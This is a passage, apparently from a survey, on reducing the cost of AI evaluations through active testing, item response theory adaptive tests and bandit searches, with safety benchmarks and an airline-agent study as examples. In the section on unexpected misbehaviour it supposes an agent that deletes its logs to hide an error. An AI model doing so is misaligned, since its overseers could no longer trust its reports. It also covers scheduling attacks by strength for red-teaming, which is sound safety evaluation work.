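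*AcTracer* (Huang, Song and colleagues, 2024) also groups cases, but by the tested model's internal activity, which an outside evaluator often can't see. Within each group, it selects the cases whose confidence scores best represent the group. Because this selection isn't random, the evaluator has no selection probabilities for correcting the estimate.

### Adding predictions to the estimate

A surrogate can also contribute to the estimate directly. The evaluator starts with its average prediction for the whole test set, then uses the judged cases to correct it. If *p<sub>i</sub>* is the predicted loss on case *i* and *q<sub>i</sub>* is the case's current selection probability, one draw gives the estimate:

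average prediction + (*ℓ<sub>i</sub>* − *p<sub>i</sub>*)/(*Nq<sub>i</sub>*)

This estimator is unbiased for the same reason as before, and it is more precise when the predictions are good. Suppose a case fails, giving a loss of 1. If the surrogate predicted a 90% chance of failure, the surprise is only 0.1. If it predicted a 1% chance, the surprise is 0.99, so a confident mistake is almost as damaging as the full loss. The best cases to select are now those with the most uncertain outcomes, rather than those most likely to fail.

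Wu, Nair and Candés (2026), in *Efficient Evaluation of LLM Performance with Statistical Guarantees*, use this approach in a method called Factorized Active Querying. Its surrogate learns from earlier models' results to predict whether a model will answer a question correctly. It represents each model and each question by a list of numbers, much like the latent-trait models in the next section. The method updates the tested model's numbers after each answer. Early in the test, it favours questions that help estimate these numbers, and later it favours those whose outcomes are most uncertain.

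Wu and colleagues used records of about 4,400 models on two collections of about 12,000 and 9,500 questions. They used the older half of the models as the history and tested the method on the newer half. With the full history, the method was as precise as uniform sampling with four to five times as many questions. For example, 1,500 questions gave the same precision as about 7,500 sampled uniformly. The gain over the strongest alternative for each budget was a factor of 1.8 to 2.4.

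The size of the gain depends on how many earlier results are available to the surrogate. When it had only 0.1% of them, the method had a slight advantage at most budgets and none at the two largest. A developer who has just written a new safety test may have no earlier results for it.

The 95% intervals contained the true accuracy close to 95% of the time, including for newer models, but they assume a budget fixed in advance. *CELEUS* (2026) removes that restriction by using each draw's estimate in an e-process. Its interval is therefore valid whenever testing stops, though its point estimate is unbiased only if the number of cases doesn't depend on the results.

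In tests on film reviews, news articles and MMLU, CELEUS stopped once its 95% interval was 5 percentage points wide. This took a median of 3,156 to 5,840 labels, 54 to 62% fewer than a standard e-process with uniform sampling. The surrogate accounts for only part of this saving, because a version of CELEUS with uniform sampling and no surrogate already needed 37 to 46% fewer labels than the standard method. Adding the surrogate and sampling cases unevenly reduced that version's label count by a further 18 to 37%.

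Being free to stop at any time increases the number of cases needed. An evaluator who fixed the sample size in advance and calculated the interval once would need at most about 1,540 randomly chosen cases for the same width. But adapting without a suitable correction can make the intervals wrong. Cer-Eval, an earlier method, regroups the cases as results arrive. In the paper's simulation designed to expose this problem, Cer-Eval's 95% intervals missed the true value 16% of the time when testing stopped, compared with 2% for CELEUS.

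### Saving runs or only judging

Some of these methods need the system's output on every case before they can choose which cases to judge, so they reduce the number of judgments but not the number of runs.

| Method | Cases the system must run | Safety data | Most that one result can count, relative to uniform sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Berrada and colleagues | All, or only the chosen ones in one version | Classifying hate speech | About 10 times |
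| *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* | Only the chosen ones | None | About 1.7 times |
| Wu and colleagues | Only the chosen ones | None | 20 times, with a typical setting |
| *CELEUS* | All | Generating toxic text | 2.5 times |

The standard version of Berrada and colleagues' method looks for cases where the surrogate's prediction differs from the tested model's output. Another version needs fewer runs of the tested model because it uses only the surrogate's uncertainty. This version still worked well in their experiments, where they used a 7-billion-parameter surrogate to choose cases for the 70-billion-parameter model.

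Saving only on judging is enough when judging makes up most of the cost. If a developer already has a million transcripts from a deployed model and wants people to read some of them, judging is almost the whole cost. In PaperBench, by contrast, an attempt costs about six times as much as judging it with the cheaper judge, so a method that requires running every attempt would save little.

Surrogates also add computation. The method based on semantic entropy needs ten answers from the surrogate for every case, which makes sense only if the surrogate takes much less computing to run than the tested model. CELEUS adds some computing time for each judged case. Not counting the surrogate's own predictions, this added time is worthwhile once a label costs more than the equivalent of about 1 to 3 milliseconds of computing. A label from a human judge, or even a language-model judge, probably costs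 far more than that.

### Misbehaviour the surrogate doesn't expect

The experiments in these papers mostly measured mistakes that many models share. A hard physics question is hard for most models, so a smaller or older model can serve as a surrogate that helps predict where a new one will go wrong. The choice of surrogate still matters. When *CELEUS* evaluated Llama 3 70B on MMLU, it needed about 2,370 labels with a surrogate from the same generation and about 2,800 with an older one. Berrada and colleagues found that a surrogate from a different model family sometimes worked better than a closely related one, possibly because its mistakes were different.

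Past results may contain no pattern that helps a surrogate predict new misbehaviour. Suppose that a new agent sometimes deletes its logs to hide an error, and no earlier model has done this. Past results on the relevant cases would all be clean, so a surrogate trained on them would confidently predict more clean results. A surrogate trained on ordinary mistakes could also miss unsafe behaviour, because an agent can complete a task perfectly while doing something unsafe. CELEUS's test on toxic text is closer to this problem than a test of factual knowledge, but toxicity is a familiar failure that many models share.

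The evaluator's chance of seeing the new behaviour then depends on the minimum selection probability. With the typical setting in Wu and colleagues' method, a case's selection probability can be as low as one twentieth of what it would be under uniform sampling. If nine of 1,000 cases trigger the new behaviour and all nine stay at this minimum, 100 draws would miss all of them about 96% of the time. Drawing just one of them would raise the estimated failure rate by about 20 percentage points.

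A less extreme allocation reduces this risk. In the transcript example, suppose nine of the 18 failures in the unflagged group are of a new kind. The table compares four ways of judging 100 transcripts, assuming failure rates of 40% and 2% in the two groups. The second row is Neyman allocation, and the third is the most uneven split the semantic-entropy method would allow.

| Flagged and unflagged transcripts judged | Standard error of the average | Expected failures found | Chance of missing the new kind |
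|---|---|---|---|
| 50 and 50 | 1.8 points | 21 | 60% |
| 28 and 72 | 1.6 points | 13 | 47% |
| 16 and 84 | 1.7 points | 8 | 41% |
| Uniform sampling | 2.2 points | 6 | 39% |

Judging 50 cases from each group finds the most failures, but mostly of the kind the surrogate already predicts. The 16–84 split is almost as likely as uniform sampling to find the kind the surrogate does not predict, and it estimates the average more precisely than the 50–50 split.

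## Adaptive tests based on item response theory

Item response theory is another way to learn from the results of earlier models. It comes from educational testing, where exam boards use it to compare students who answered different questions. The theory describes each system by a single number, its latent trait, and each case by one or two more. An evaluator can't observe the latent trait directly but can infer it from the system's results, then use these numbers to predict how likely the system is to pass a given case. A computerised adaptive test uses the predictions to choose cases, giving harder ones to a system that keeps passing and easier ones to a system that keeps failing.

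### Difficulty and discrimination

Let *θ* be the system's trait, with higher values for systems that pass more often. In a safety test, a pass is a clean run. Case *i* has a difficulty *b<sub>i</sub>* on the same scale. In the one-parameter logistic model, the probability of a pass is:

*P<sub>i</sub>*(*θ*) = 1/(1 + *e*<sup>−*a*(*θ* − *b<sub>i</sub>*)</sup>)

The discrimination, *a*, sets how steeply this probability rises with the trait. It is the same for every case in this model, but the two-parameter logistic model gives each case its own discrimination, *a<sub>i</sub>*. In both models, a system whose trait equals a case's difficulty passes half the time. If the trait is one unit higher than the difficulty, the system passes 82% of the time when the discrimination is 1.5, but 62% when it is 0.5. A case with low discrimination therefore provides little evidence about which of two systems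 is better.

Fisher information is the precision that one run of a case adds to the estimate of *θ*. In the two-parameter model, it is:

*I<sub>i</sub>*(*θ*) = *a<sub>i</sub>*² × *P<sub>i</sub>*(*θ*) × [1 − *P<sub>i</sub>*(*θ*)]

Information adds up across cases, and the standard error of the estimate is one divided by the square root of the total. Like the variance in Neyman allocation, information is highest when the outcome is most uncertain.

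If a case has a discrimination of 1.5 and its difficulty matches the system's trait, the pass probability is 50% and the information is 2.25 × 0.25, or 0.5625. If the trait is two units above the difficulty, the system passes 95% of the time and the information falls to about 0.102. A standard error of 0.3 requires total information of 1/0.3², or about 11.1, which takes 20 matched cases or 110 easy ones. Matched cases with half the discrimination provide a quarter of the information each, so the evaluator would need about 80 of them.

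These have to be different cases, because the model assumes that results are independent once the trait is known, and repeated runs of one case violate that assumption.

### The adaptive loop

An adaptive test has five steps:

1. Run every case on a group of earlier models, and fit each case's difficulty and discrimination to the results. This is calibration.
2. Start the new system at a trait estimate of 0, which is usually the average of the calibration group.
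3. Run the case that has the most information at the current estimate.
4. Update the estimate using all the results so far.
5. Return to step 3 until the standard error reaches a target or the budget runs out.

Suppose the evaluator starts with a standard normal prior for the trait, and every case has a discrimination of 1.5. If the system passes a case of difficulty 0, the most probable value of *θ* rises to 0.49, so the next case should have a difficulty near 0.49. If the system fails that case, the estimate falls to 0.13. Changes in the estimate become smaller as results accumulate. The standard error in step 5 comes from the logistic model, so stopping at a set precision is only as reliable as the model's description of the cases.

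### How much the tests save

Zheng, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Computerized Adaptive Testing for Cost-effective Evaluation of Large Language Models*, gave 38 models a multiple-choice test of medical knowledge. The bank held 2,815 questions, with difficulties estimated from the results of more than 40,000 Chinese medical students. Each test ended when the standard error fell to about 0.3. This took 37 questions on average, and the time per model fell from nearly seven hours to about eight minutes.

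Most of this saving comes from accepting a standard error of 0.3, which random selection can also reach. In simulations, random selection needed 89 questions to do so and adaptive selection needed 58. Random selection alone would therefore avoid running 97% of the full bank.

The length of each test depended on how closely the difficulty of the questions matched the model's trait. Three models with traits between 0.10 and 0.25 needed 23 questions each. OpenAI's o1, the strongest model, needed 73 because its trait of 2.25 was above the difficulty of the hardest question in the bank, which was 1.44.

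Zheng and colleagues also report that the adaptive test ranked all 38 models in exactly the same order as the full bank. This is surprising because neighbouring models differed by only 0.08 on average, so errors of about 0.3 should have reversed roughly four in ten neighbouring pairs.

*Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) compared adaptive tests with random samples directly, using results from more than 3,000 models on five public benchmarks. Its method, ATLAS, adds a third parameter for the chance of guessing correctly. ATLAS uses between 30 and 500 questions and picks each one at random from the five most informative, so that it doesn't rely too heavily on one type. On HellaSwag, a common-sense test with 5,600 questions, 41 adaptive questions gave an average error of 0.157 on the trait scale, compared with 0.240 for 100 random ones. The gain was much smaller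 on WinoGrande, another common-sense test, where the error was 0.155 for 70 adaptive questions and 0.167 for 100 random ones.

*Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (Hofmann, Heineman et al., 2025) calibrated six benchmarks on 102 models, then tested six other models at many points during their training. With 50 questions per benchmark, scores from random sampling fluctuated about three times as much between training stages as scores from its adaptive method, Fluid Benchmarking. The paper also used scores on one benchmark to predict a model's rank on another that measures the same ability. With ten questions, the average error was 20 places for random sampling and 10 for Fluid Benchmarking. About 60% of this improvement came from scoring random questions with the two-parameter model, and the rest came from choosing questions adaptively. With 500 questions, the errors were 9.1 and 8.3 places.

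When Hofmann and colleagues stopped each test once it reached a set precision, the number of questions varied over the model's training. On HellaSwag, one model needed about 20 questions early in training and more than 80 midway through.

### Graded scores and close competitors

Safety judges often rate how harmful a response is instead of just passing or failing it. *Confident Rankings with Fewer Items* (Balkır, Pernthaller and colleagues, 2026) extended adaptive testing to scores between 0 and 1. The paper assumes that a score is normally distributed around *P*, the pass probability from the one-parameter model, with a variance of *kP*(1 − *P*). The constant *k* measures how noisy the scores are and is estimated from the calibration results. The information from one case is then approximately *P*(1 − *P*)/*k*.

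One method ranks several models at once. It gives more test cases to neighbouring models whose order is still uncertain, and stops once it reaches 95% confidence in the order of every neighbouring pair. Because testing either model in a pair helps to determine their order, the method tends to test the cheaper one.

The experiments compared four models at a time on tasks such as translation and summarising documents, with a budget equivalent to 20 cases per model. The method put about 88% of pairs in the right order, compared with 81% for random sampling with the same budget. Of the pairs it ordered, about 99% were correct, but it declared 51% of pairs ties, whereas only 26% were ties on the full test.

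These tests used about 2% of the cases, but that figure leaves out calibration, which took 68 full evaluations for each comparison. Balkır and colleagues estimate that it takes about 70 later evaluations to save as many runs as calibration used. A developer who plans to run a new safety test on five models would need more runs for calibration than for testing all five on every case.

### Faulty cases

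Calibration can also reveal mistakes in the test. In *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, Land and Bikel (2026) looked for wrong official answers in seven benchmarks, using results from 114 models. For each question, they fitted one curve that assumes an extremely strong model would always give the official answer, and another that assumes it never would. If the second curve fits better, stronger models disagree with the official answer more often, which suggests that the answer is wrong. Of the 200 most suspicious questions, 95% had a wrong official answer according to reference labels from GPT-5.4, which combined the judgments of several strong models. Both the method and the check therefore relied partly on strong models disagreeing with the official answer.

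Adaptive selection tends to avoid faulty questions because they usually have low discrimination. In 100-question tests drawn from MMLU, Hofmann and colleagues found an average of 0.75 mislabelled questions with random sampling and 0.01 with Fluid Benchmarking.

Safety tests contain similar errors. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Application*, a chapter of a textbook on measuring AI systems, mentions a prompt set that labeled a request for tips on using adult dating apps as harmful. If better models answer that request and weaker ones refuse, the scores will look like those for a question with a wrong answer key.

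But a real hazard can produce the same pattern, because a more capable model may fail a case by carrying out a harmful task that weaker models attempt and get wrong. Balkır and colleagues remove cases on which weaker models score higher, and Li and colleagues remove cases that are nearly unrelated to the total score. In a safety test, these filters could remove the cases that reveal dangers that grow with capability, so someone should read the flagged cases before dropping them.

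### Comparing systems that took different tests

Suppose that system A passes 80% of cases with a difficulty of −1, while system B passes 50% of cases with a difficulty of 1, and that all the cases have a discrimination of 1.5. Under the model, A's estimated trait is about −0.08 and B's is 1. B's estimate is higher despite its lower pass rate because its test was much harder.

This comparison requires all difficulties to be on one scale, and the scale has no natural zero. As Land and Bikel point out, adding the same amount to every trait and every difficulty doesn't change the predictions. If two laboratories calibrate separate sets of cases on separate groups of models, a trait of 1 in one laboratory could correspond to 0 in the other. The laboratories can link their scales by running some of the same models, or some of the same cases, in both calibrations. ATLAS uses the first approach.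 Li and colleagues divided each benchmark into parts, calibrated the parts separately, and aligned them using the models, all of which had answered every question.

Linking does not help if a case is harder for one system than for another with the same trait level. For example, a developer may have trained a model to refuse a published attack that worked on most earlier models. The test would count each refusal as strong evidence of general robustness, although the model might comply with a slightly different attack. Stanford AIMS Lab suggests maintaining banks of attacks the way exam boards protect their questions, because models learn to resist known attacks.

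The judge can cause the same problem. Suppose two systems both fail 5% of the time and the judge catches 90% of failures. If the judge wrongly flags 1% of the first system's safe responses and 5% of the second's, their measured failure rates will be about 5.5% and 9.3%. An adaptive test would then give the two systems different trait estimates.

### Adaptive tests on safety benchmarks

In one chapter, Stanford AIMS Lab argues for treating robustness as a latent trait. Each test case is an attack, its difficulty is the attack's strength, and the system passes by resisting it. After a moderate attack, the evaluator tries a stronger one if the system resisted and a weaker one if it gave in. This avoids using runs on attacks that every system resists or that none can. Evaluators could also reuse a calibrated bank of attacks instead of inventing new ones for every test. The lab claims that adaptive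 testing needs about a third to a half as many cases for the same precision, but the chapter includes no experiment with real attacks to support this.

In *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026) applied Fluid Benchmarking to six safety benchmarks, using results from 29 to 82 models on each. They knew of no earlier work that had used the characteristics of individual test cases to make safety testing more efficient. To evaluate the method, they repeatedly set aside ten models, calibrated on the others, and checked how well a short test reproduced the ten models' ranking on the full benchmark.

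The table gives rank correlations, where 1 means an identical order. With ten models, a correlation of 0.90 means a typical model is ranked about one place too high or too low. For each benchmark except SafetyBench, the table shows the smallest number of cases tried that gave the adaptive test a correlation of at least 0.90.

| Benchmark | Cases in full | Cases run | Adaptive test | Random sampling |
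|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIR-Bench 2024 | 5,694 | 6 | 0.91 | 0.73 |
| Anthropic Red Team | 1,000 | 51 | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 100 | 20 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| WMDP (biology) | 1,273 | 78 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| HarmBench | 400 | 17 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| SafetyBench | 11,435 | Over 3,000 | 0.82 | 0.97 |

The adaptive test did clearly better than random sampling on three benchmarks and slightly better on WMDP, which measures knowledge relevant to biological weapons. On HarmBench, random sampling did slightly better. On SafetyBench, a set of multiple-choice questions, the adaptive test was ahead only in very short tests. Random sampling passed 0.90 there after about 556 cases, but the adaptive test hadn't reached it after 3,000.

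Spagliardi and colleagues expected the largest gains on benchmarks where discrimination varies most between cases, because a few cases would then be much more useful than the rest. SafetyBench has some of the most variable discriminations of the six benchmarks, so an evaluator can't rely on that variation to predict whether an adaptive test will help.

A fixed set of informative cases did almost as well as the adaptive test on several benchmarks. With six AIR-Bench cases, the fixed set had a correlation of 0.88, compared with 0.91 for the adaptive test. With a fixed set, every system takes the same test and the evaluator can send all the runs at once.

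### Whether safety is one trait

The rankings show that many safety cases separate the same models, but not that all safety failures have a common cause. Spagliardi and colleagues acknowledge that a model could resist direct harmful requests but be vulnerable to prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material that the model reads. That model could get the same trait score as one whose weakness is direct harmful requests.

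Their evidence that the model fits is weak on this point. The predicted pass rate for each case was close to the observed one, but the model has a separate difficulty for every case, so it could match these averages even if the benchmark measured several traits. A stricter test is whether one factor explains most of the pattern in the results. Zheng and colleagues ran this test on the medical students' answers and found that the largest factor was about 7.5 times as strong as the next. Hofmann and colleagues got worse results with a single trait for all six of their capability benchmarks than with a separate trait for each.

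The evaluator can measure each type of failure as a separate trait, but this saves fewer runs. If each trait requires 20 matched cases, ten types of failure take 200 runs instead of 20. With only one trait, most of the adaptive test's cases may come from the type on which earlier models differed most. Li and colleagues therefore recommend that short tests include a minimum share of cases from each topic.

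Another problem is that adaptive tests avoid cases that nearly every model passes, because these provide little information about the trait. If a system's trait is four units above the difficulty of a case with a discrimination of 1.5, the item response model predicts a 0.25% chance of failure, and the case provides about a hundredth of the information it would if its difficulty equaled the trait. Calibration may remove such cases altogether. ATLAS drops any question that more than 95% of models answer correctly, so it could drop one that nearly 150 of 3,000 models got wrong. Land and Bikel removed the 8% of questions on which every generative model gave the same answer, and a large share of these were about safety.

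A system that fails an easy case may be more dangerous than one that fails a difficult case. Zheng and colleagues warn that language models can succeed on complex medical questions but lack basic knowledge that is critical to safety. A test that assumes anyone who passes the hard cases will pass the easy ones is likely to miss these gaps.

Calibration on older models makes these assumptions riskier. When Li and colleagues calibrated a science benchmark on models released before May 2024 and tested later ones, the average error in the trait was 0.126, compared with 0.084 for a random split of models. Hofmann and colleagues add that questions no earlier model could answer have no meaningful difficulty beyond "very hard". A new model that can answer some of them will quickly reach questions that the scale can't rank by difficulty. In a safety test, this would happen with attacks that every earlier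 model failed to resist.

A severe failure may hardly change the score. Suppose a system has passed 10 of 20 matched cases, each with a discrimination of 1.5, giving a trait estimate of 0 and a standard error of 0.3. It then fails a much easier case, with a difficulty of −2, by helping a user plan a murder. Without a prior, the estimate falls by only 0.13, less than half the standard error. It would fall by the same amount if the failure were a rude remark. Graded scores could record the failure's severity, but averaging them into one trait would still dilute it. The evaluator should report severe failures separately, whatever the score.

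### Rankings and failure rates

An evaluator can rank models without measuring any of their failure rates precisely. Six adaptively chosen cases were enough to rank models reasonably well on AIR-Bench. But if a system passed six randomly chosen cases, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate would still be 39%. AIR-Bench covers 314 categories of risk, so six cases leave at least 308 untested.

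The trait scale can also make differences between failure rates hard to interpret. On the Anthropic Red Team benchmark, 67 of 77 models passed more than 95% of the cases, but their traits ranged from 1.19 to 6.06. Models with failure rates of 4.3% and 0.1% were nearly five units apart. This spread helps when choosing the safest of several models, but a developer who must keep the failure rate below 1% needs to know the actual rates.

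An evaluator can convert a trait into a failure rate by using the actual results for the cases they ran and the predicted failure probability, 1 − *P<sub>i</sub>*(*θ*), for the rest. Li and colleagues did the equivalent for correct answers. On HellaSwag, 41 adaptive questions gave an average error of 2.0 percentage points, compared with 2.4 for 100 random ones. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, the error was 2.3 points with 48 adaptive questions and 2.1 with 100 random ones. The adaptive tests therefore reached a similar error with roughly half as many questions. But an error of two points is too large to distinguish a system that fails 1% of the time from one that fails 3% of the time.

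The converted rate also depends on how well the model predicts the results of cases that weren't run. An adaptive test that always runs the most informative case gives the others no chance of selection, so reweighting can't correct its estimate as it can in active testing. An evaluator who needs both a ranking and a failure rate should keep part of the budget for randomly chosen cases. The evaluator can then use the model's predictions to make the estimate from those cases more precise, as in Wu and colleagues' method.

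## Searching for failures with bandit algorithms

The adaptive tests in the last section favour cases whose outcome is uncertain. An evaluator who wants to collect failures for developers to study and fix would instead return to the cases that fail most often, but finding those requires trying many cases. A bandit algorithm repeatedly picks one of several options, balancing those that have given good results against those it has hardly tried.

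Bandit algorithms are named after the "one-armed bandit", an old term for a slot machine. A gambler facing a row of machines with unknown payout rates must decide whether to keep playing the best one so far or try another that might be better. In a safety test, each machine is a case or a region, and each play is one run. The reward is 1 if the run fails and 0 if it is clean, so the best machines are the cases or regions with the highest failure rates.

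### Choosing the next run

The simplest rule, called greedy, always runs the case with the highest estimated failure rate. *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (Russo, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) shows how this rule can get stuck. Suppose three cases fail 90%, 80% and 70% of the time, and the evaluator starts with an estimate of 50% for each. If the third case runs first and fails twice, its estimate rises to 75%. Further runs will bring the estimate close to 70%, which is still above 50%, so the greedy rule may never try the two cases that fail more often.

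An epsilon-greedy rule avoids this by picking a case at random in some runs, such as 10% of them, and following the greedy rule in the rest. However, it wastes some of its random picks. Suppose region A has failed in 600 of 1,000 runs, region B in 400 of 1,000, and region C in 2 of 5. Region C could turn out to fail more often than A, but region B almost certainly won't, and the rule still explores B as often as C.

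An upper confidence bound gives a bonus to options with few runs. One common version, UCB1, tries every option once. After that, according to *Algorithms for multi-armed bandit problems* (2014), it picks the option with the highest value of:

observed failure rate + √(2 ln *t*/*n*)

Here *t* is the total number of runs so far and *n* is the number of runs of that option. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019) explains that an option can have a high bound either because its average reward is high or because the algorithm has rarely tried it. After 20 runs, a region with six failures in ten runs has a bound of 1.37, one with a single failure in eight runs has 0.99, and one with no failures in two runs has 1.73. UCB1 would therefore test the third region next. If two more runs there produced no failures, its bound would fall to 1.24 and UCB1 would switch to the region with six failures.

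Two of these bounds started above 1, although a failure rate cannot exceed 1. In a short test, the bonus can matter more than the results. UCB1 is also a poor choice when there are more cases than runs. For example, a test of 70 cases with a budget of 50 runs would end before the algorithm made any adaptive choices.

### Three steps of Thompson sampling

William Thompson proposed another method, now called Thompson sampling, in 1933 for clinical trials. It keeps a posterior distribution for each option's failure rate. Before each run, it draws one failure rate from each distribution and picks the option with the highest draw. The table shows three steps with three cases as the options, all starting from Beta(1, 1). The draws are made up but typical.

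| Step | Draw for A | Draw for B | Draw for C | Case run | Result | New distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.35 | 0.81 | 0.52 | B | Failure | B: Beta(2, 1) |
| 2 | 0.44 | 0.63 | 0.92 | C | Clean | C: Beta(1, 2) |
| 3 | 0.58 | 0.75 | 0.21 | B | Failure | B: Beta(3, 1) |

In step 2, C got the run because it had the higher draw, even though B had already failed. After step 3, the estimated failure rates are 50% for A, 75% for B and 33% for C. Each case's chance of getting the fourth run equals the posterior probability that it has the highest failure rate, which is 23% for A, 70% for B and 7% for C. In the example with 1,000 runs in regions A and B, Thompson sampling would pick A 82% of the time, C 18% of the time and B almost never.

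Because the draws are random, the evaluator can fill a batch of ten runs by drawing ten times from the same distributions. UCB1 would assign the whole batch to one case unless the evaluator modified the algorithm.

Russo and colleagues warn that Thompson sampling can do badly when time is short. Exploration helps only if enough runs remain to use the results. When there are fewer runs than options, staying with the best of the first few tried may yield more reward than exploring further.

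### Finding failures or reducing uncertainty

The choice of reward matters more than the choice of algorithm. In the earlier example with a limit of 40%, a bandit that earns a reward for each failure would favour the case that had failed nine times in eleven runs. An evaluator counting the cases above the limit would learn far more from another run of the case that had run twice without failing. TS-Neyman, from the section on variance, also uses Thompson sampling, but it earns its reward by making the average more precise.

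The results of a search for failures are also hard to use for other purposes. The share of runs that fail will usually overstate the system's failure rate, and the search may stop testing a region after a few runs without a failure.

### The airline-agent study

In September 2026, Maji and Ghose Chowdhury tested this kind of search on an AI agent that handles airline customers' requests, such as booking, changing or cancelling a flight. They used 50 scenarios from τ-bench, a public benchmark for agents that talk to users, and added 20 of their own. OpenAI's GPT-4o played both the agent and the customer. A run counted as a failure if the agent's actions or their final result didn't match a reference answer.

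They recorded 824 runs, 6 to 17 per scenario, and used them to simulate tests. In each simulation, they shuffled each scenario's runs. Whenever a policy (a rule for choosing the next run) picked a scenario, they revealed the next of that scenario's shuffled runs. They did this 30 times, using the same 30 shuffles for every policy.

Each scenario also had a fixed severity score:

- 5 if the task requires an irreversible action
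- 4 if it requires changing data and involves a payment or confirmation
- 3 if it requires any other change
- 1 if the agent only has to look something up

A policy's score is the sum of the severities of all its failed runs. The study compared six policies:

- Uniform sampling runs the scenarios in a shuffled order and starts again after the last one.
- Random sampling picks any scenario that still has unused runs.
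- The failure-rate policy is epsilon-greedy. It picks the scenario with the highest observed failure rate 90% of the time, and treats untested scenarios as if they always failed.
- The risk-aware policy works the same way, but multiplies each failure rate by the scenario's severity.
- Plain Thompson sampling multiplies each draw by the scenario's severity.
- Contextual Thompson sampling adds 17 facts known before the first run, such as whether the task involves a payment and how many passengers are travelling.

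The contextual policy fits a logistic regression to all the results so far and uses it to predict each scenario's failure rate. The prediction counts as much as two runs of that scenario. For example, if the regression predicts a 70% failure rate for an untested scenario, that scenario's distribution starts at Beta(2.4, 1.6), which has a mean of 60%.

Maji and Ghose Chowdhury also calculated the score of an oracle that is given every result in advance and selects the most severe failures first. The table shows each policy's score after 50 runs and its share of the oracle's score at four budgets.

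| Policy | Score at 50 runs | Share at 50 runs | Share at 100 | Share at 300 | Share at 700 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 62.2 | 24.9% | 26.4% | 37.0% | 81.2% |
| Random | 59.9 | 23.9% | 26.3% | 36.5% | 82.4% |
| Failure-rate | 166.2 | 66.5% | 76.0% | 70.4% | 99.9% |
| Risk-aware | 205.3 | 82.1% | 81.3% | 82.5% | 99.9% |
| Plain Thompson | 204.5 | 81.8% | 77.7% | 90.3% | 99.7% |
| Contextual Thompson | 215.4 | 86.1% | 79.7% | 90.1% | 99.7% |

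With 50 runs, the contextual policy scored 3.5 times as much as uniform sampling. With 700 of the 824 runs, it scored only 1.2 times as much, because any policy that uses most of the recorded runs will find most of the failures.

Part of the gain comes from avoiding the 24 scenarios, out of 70, that never failed. Uniform sampling used 34.2% of its first 50 runs on them, while the contextual policy used 2.8%, or between one and two runs. The contextual policy would therefore typically leave at least 22 of the 24 untested in those 50 runs. The paper warns that an evaluator should treat such scenarios as unexamined, not as safe.

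### Which ingredient helped

The simple risk-aware policy achieved 93% of the contextual policy's gain over uniform sampling at 50 runs. It needs only a record of past failures and a severity score, without posterior distributions or regression.

The 17 facts helped most at the start, when the policy had few results to learn from. They added 10.9 points to plain Thompson sampling's score at 50 runs and 9.7 at 100, but made no significant difference at larger budgets. Removing the four facts that determine severity didn't significantly change the results, so the benefit did not come from counting severity twice. Results from earlier tests could also help at the start, though *Budgeted Attack Scheduling for LLM Red-Teaming* (2026) found that rankings from past tests become outdated when defences change, and that feedback from the current test then helps.

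Thompson sampling's exploration helped at medium budgets. The contextual policy beat the risk-aware one by 76.1 points at 300 runs and 45.8 at 500, but did not differ significantly from it at 100, 150 or 200. Plain Thompson sampling did about as well as the contextual policy at 300 and 500 runs, so the gain did not come from the contextual policy's extra information. The risk-aware policy chooses 10% of its runs at random throughout, whereas Thompson sampling explores less as its estimates become more certain.

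Any of the six policies that used severity also used feedback. The study therefore doesn't show how much of the gain an evaluator could achieve by running the most severe scenarios first, in a fixed order.

### How common the failures were

The paper's cost figures imply that agent failures were common in this test, although the paper describes them as rare. Multiplying each policy's cost by its failures per dollar gives about 22 failures in 50 runs (over 40%) for uniform sampling and 44 for the contextual policy.

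The contextual policy found twice as many failures as uniform sampling. The rest of its 3.5-fold advantage comes from severity, which averaged 4.9 per failure, compared with 2.9 for uniform sampling. The failure-rate policy, which ignores severity, found about 42 failures.

The severity score describes the task rather than what went wrong. If a task requires cancelling a flight and cancellation counts as irreversible, an agent that does nothing gets the same 5 points as one that cancels the wrong flight, which could do much more harm. An evaluator who wants to find harmful behaviour would have to score the outcome of each run.

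The contextual policy scored 3,207 points per dollar and uniform sampling scored 636, a ratio of five to one, but these figures leave out the agent's cost. The simulated customer cost only about 10 cents for 50 uniformly chosen runs and 7 cents for the contextual policy's runs. If the agent cost much more than the simulated customer, and about the same for every run, the ratio would be close to 3.5.

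GPT-4o is old by late 2026, and a newer agent would probably fail less often on these tasks. If it failed in 2% of runs, 50 uniformly chosen runs would produce one failure on average, and none 36% of the time. With so few failures, an adaptive policy would have little to learn from.

The 30 simulations all reuse the same 824 runs. They show how much the results depend on the order of those runs, but not whether the same policy would do best with another agent or another set of scenarios. Unlike in a live test, a policy could also run a scenario at most 17 times, because no scenario had more recorded runs than that.

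### Repeated failures of one scenario

The score counts every failure, even if the same scenario has failed before. This makes the comparison with uniform sampling misleading for an evaluator who wants to know how many different things can go wrong. Uniform sampling's 50 runs covered 50 different scenarios, so its about 22 failures each came from a different scenario. The contextual policy's 44 failures could have come from as few as three scenarios, though the actual number was probably higher because the policy also explores.

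The reward encourages this repetition. Suppose a scenario with a severity of 5 has failed in all three of its runs. With a Beta(1, 1) prior, its estimated failure rate is 80%, so another run earns 4 points on average. A first run of an untested scenario earns 2.5 points on average if the scenario has the same severity, and 0.5 if it is a lookup task. In 80% of rounds, plain Thompson sampling would draw a higher value for the failing scenario than for a given untested scenario of the same severity.

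The evaluator could instead reward only the first failure of each scenario. The table shows the expected reward from the next run under both rules, assuming equal severities and a Beta(1, 1) prior.

| Results so far | Reward for every failure | Reward for each new failing scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Three failures in three runs | 0.80 | 0 |
| No runs | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| One clean run | 0.33 | 0.33 |
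| Two clean runs | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Under the new rule, an untested scenario is always the best choice. With 70 scenarios and 50 runs, the best plan would be to run 50 different scenarios once each, as uniform sampling does. An adaptive policy could still do better by using information about the scenarios. For example, if several tasks with date changes had failed, it could try other tasks with date changes next.

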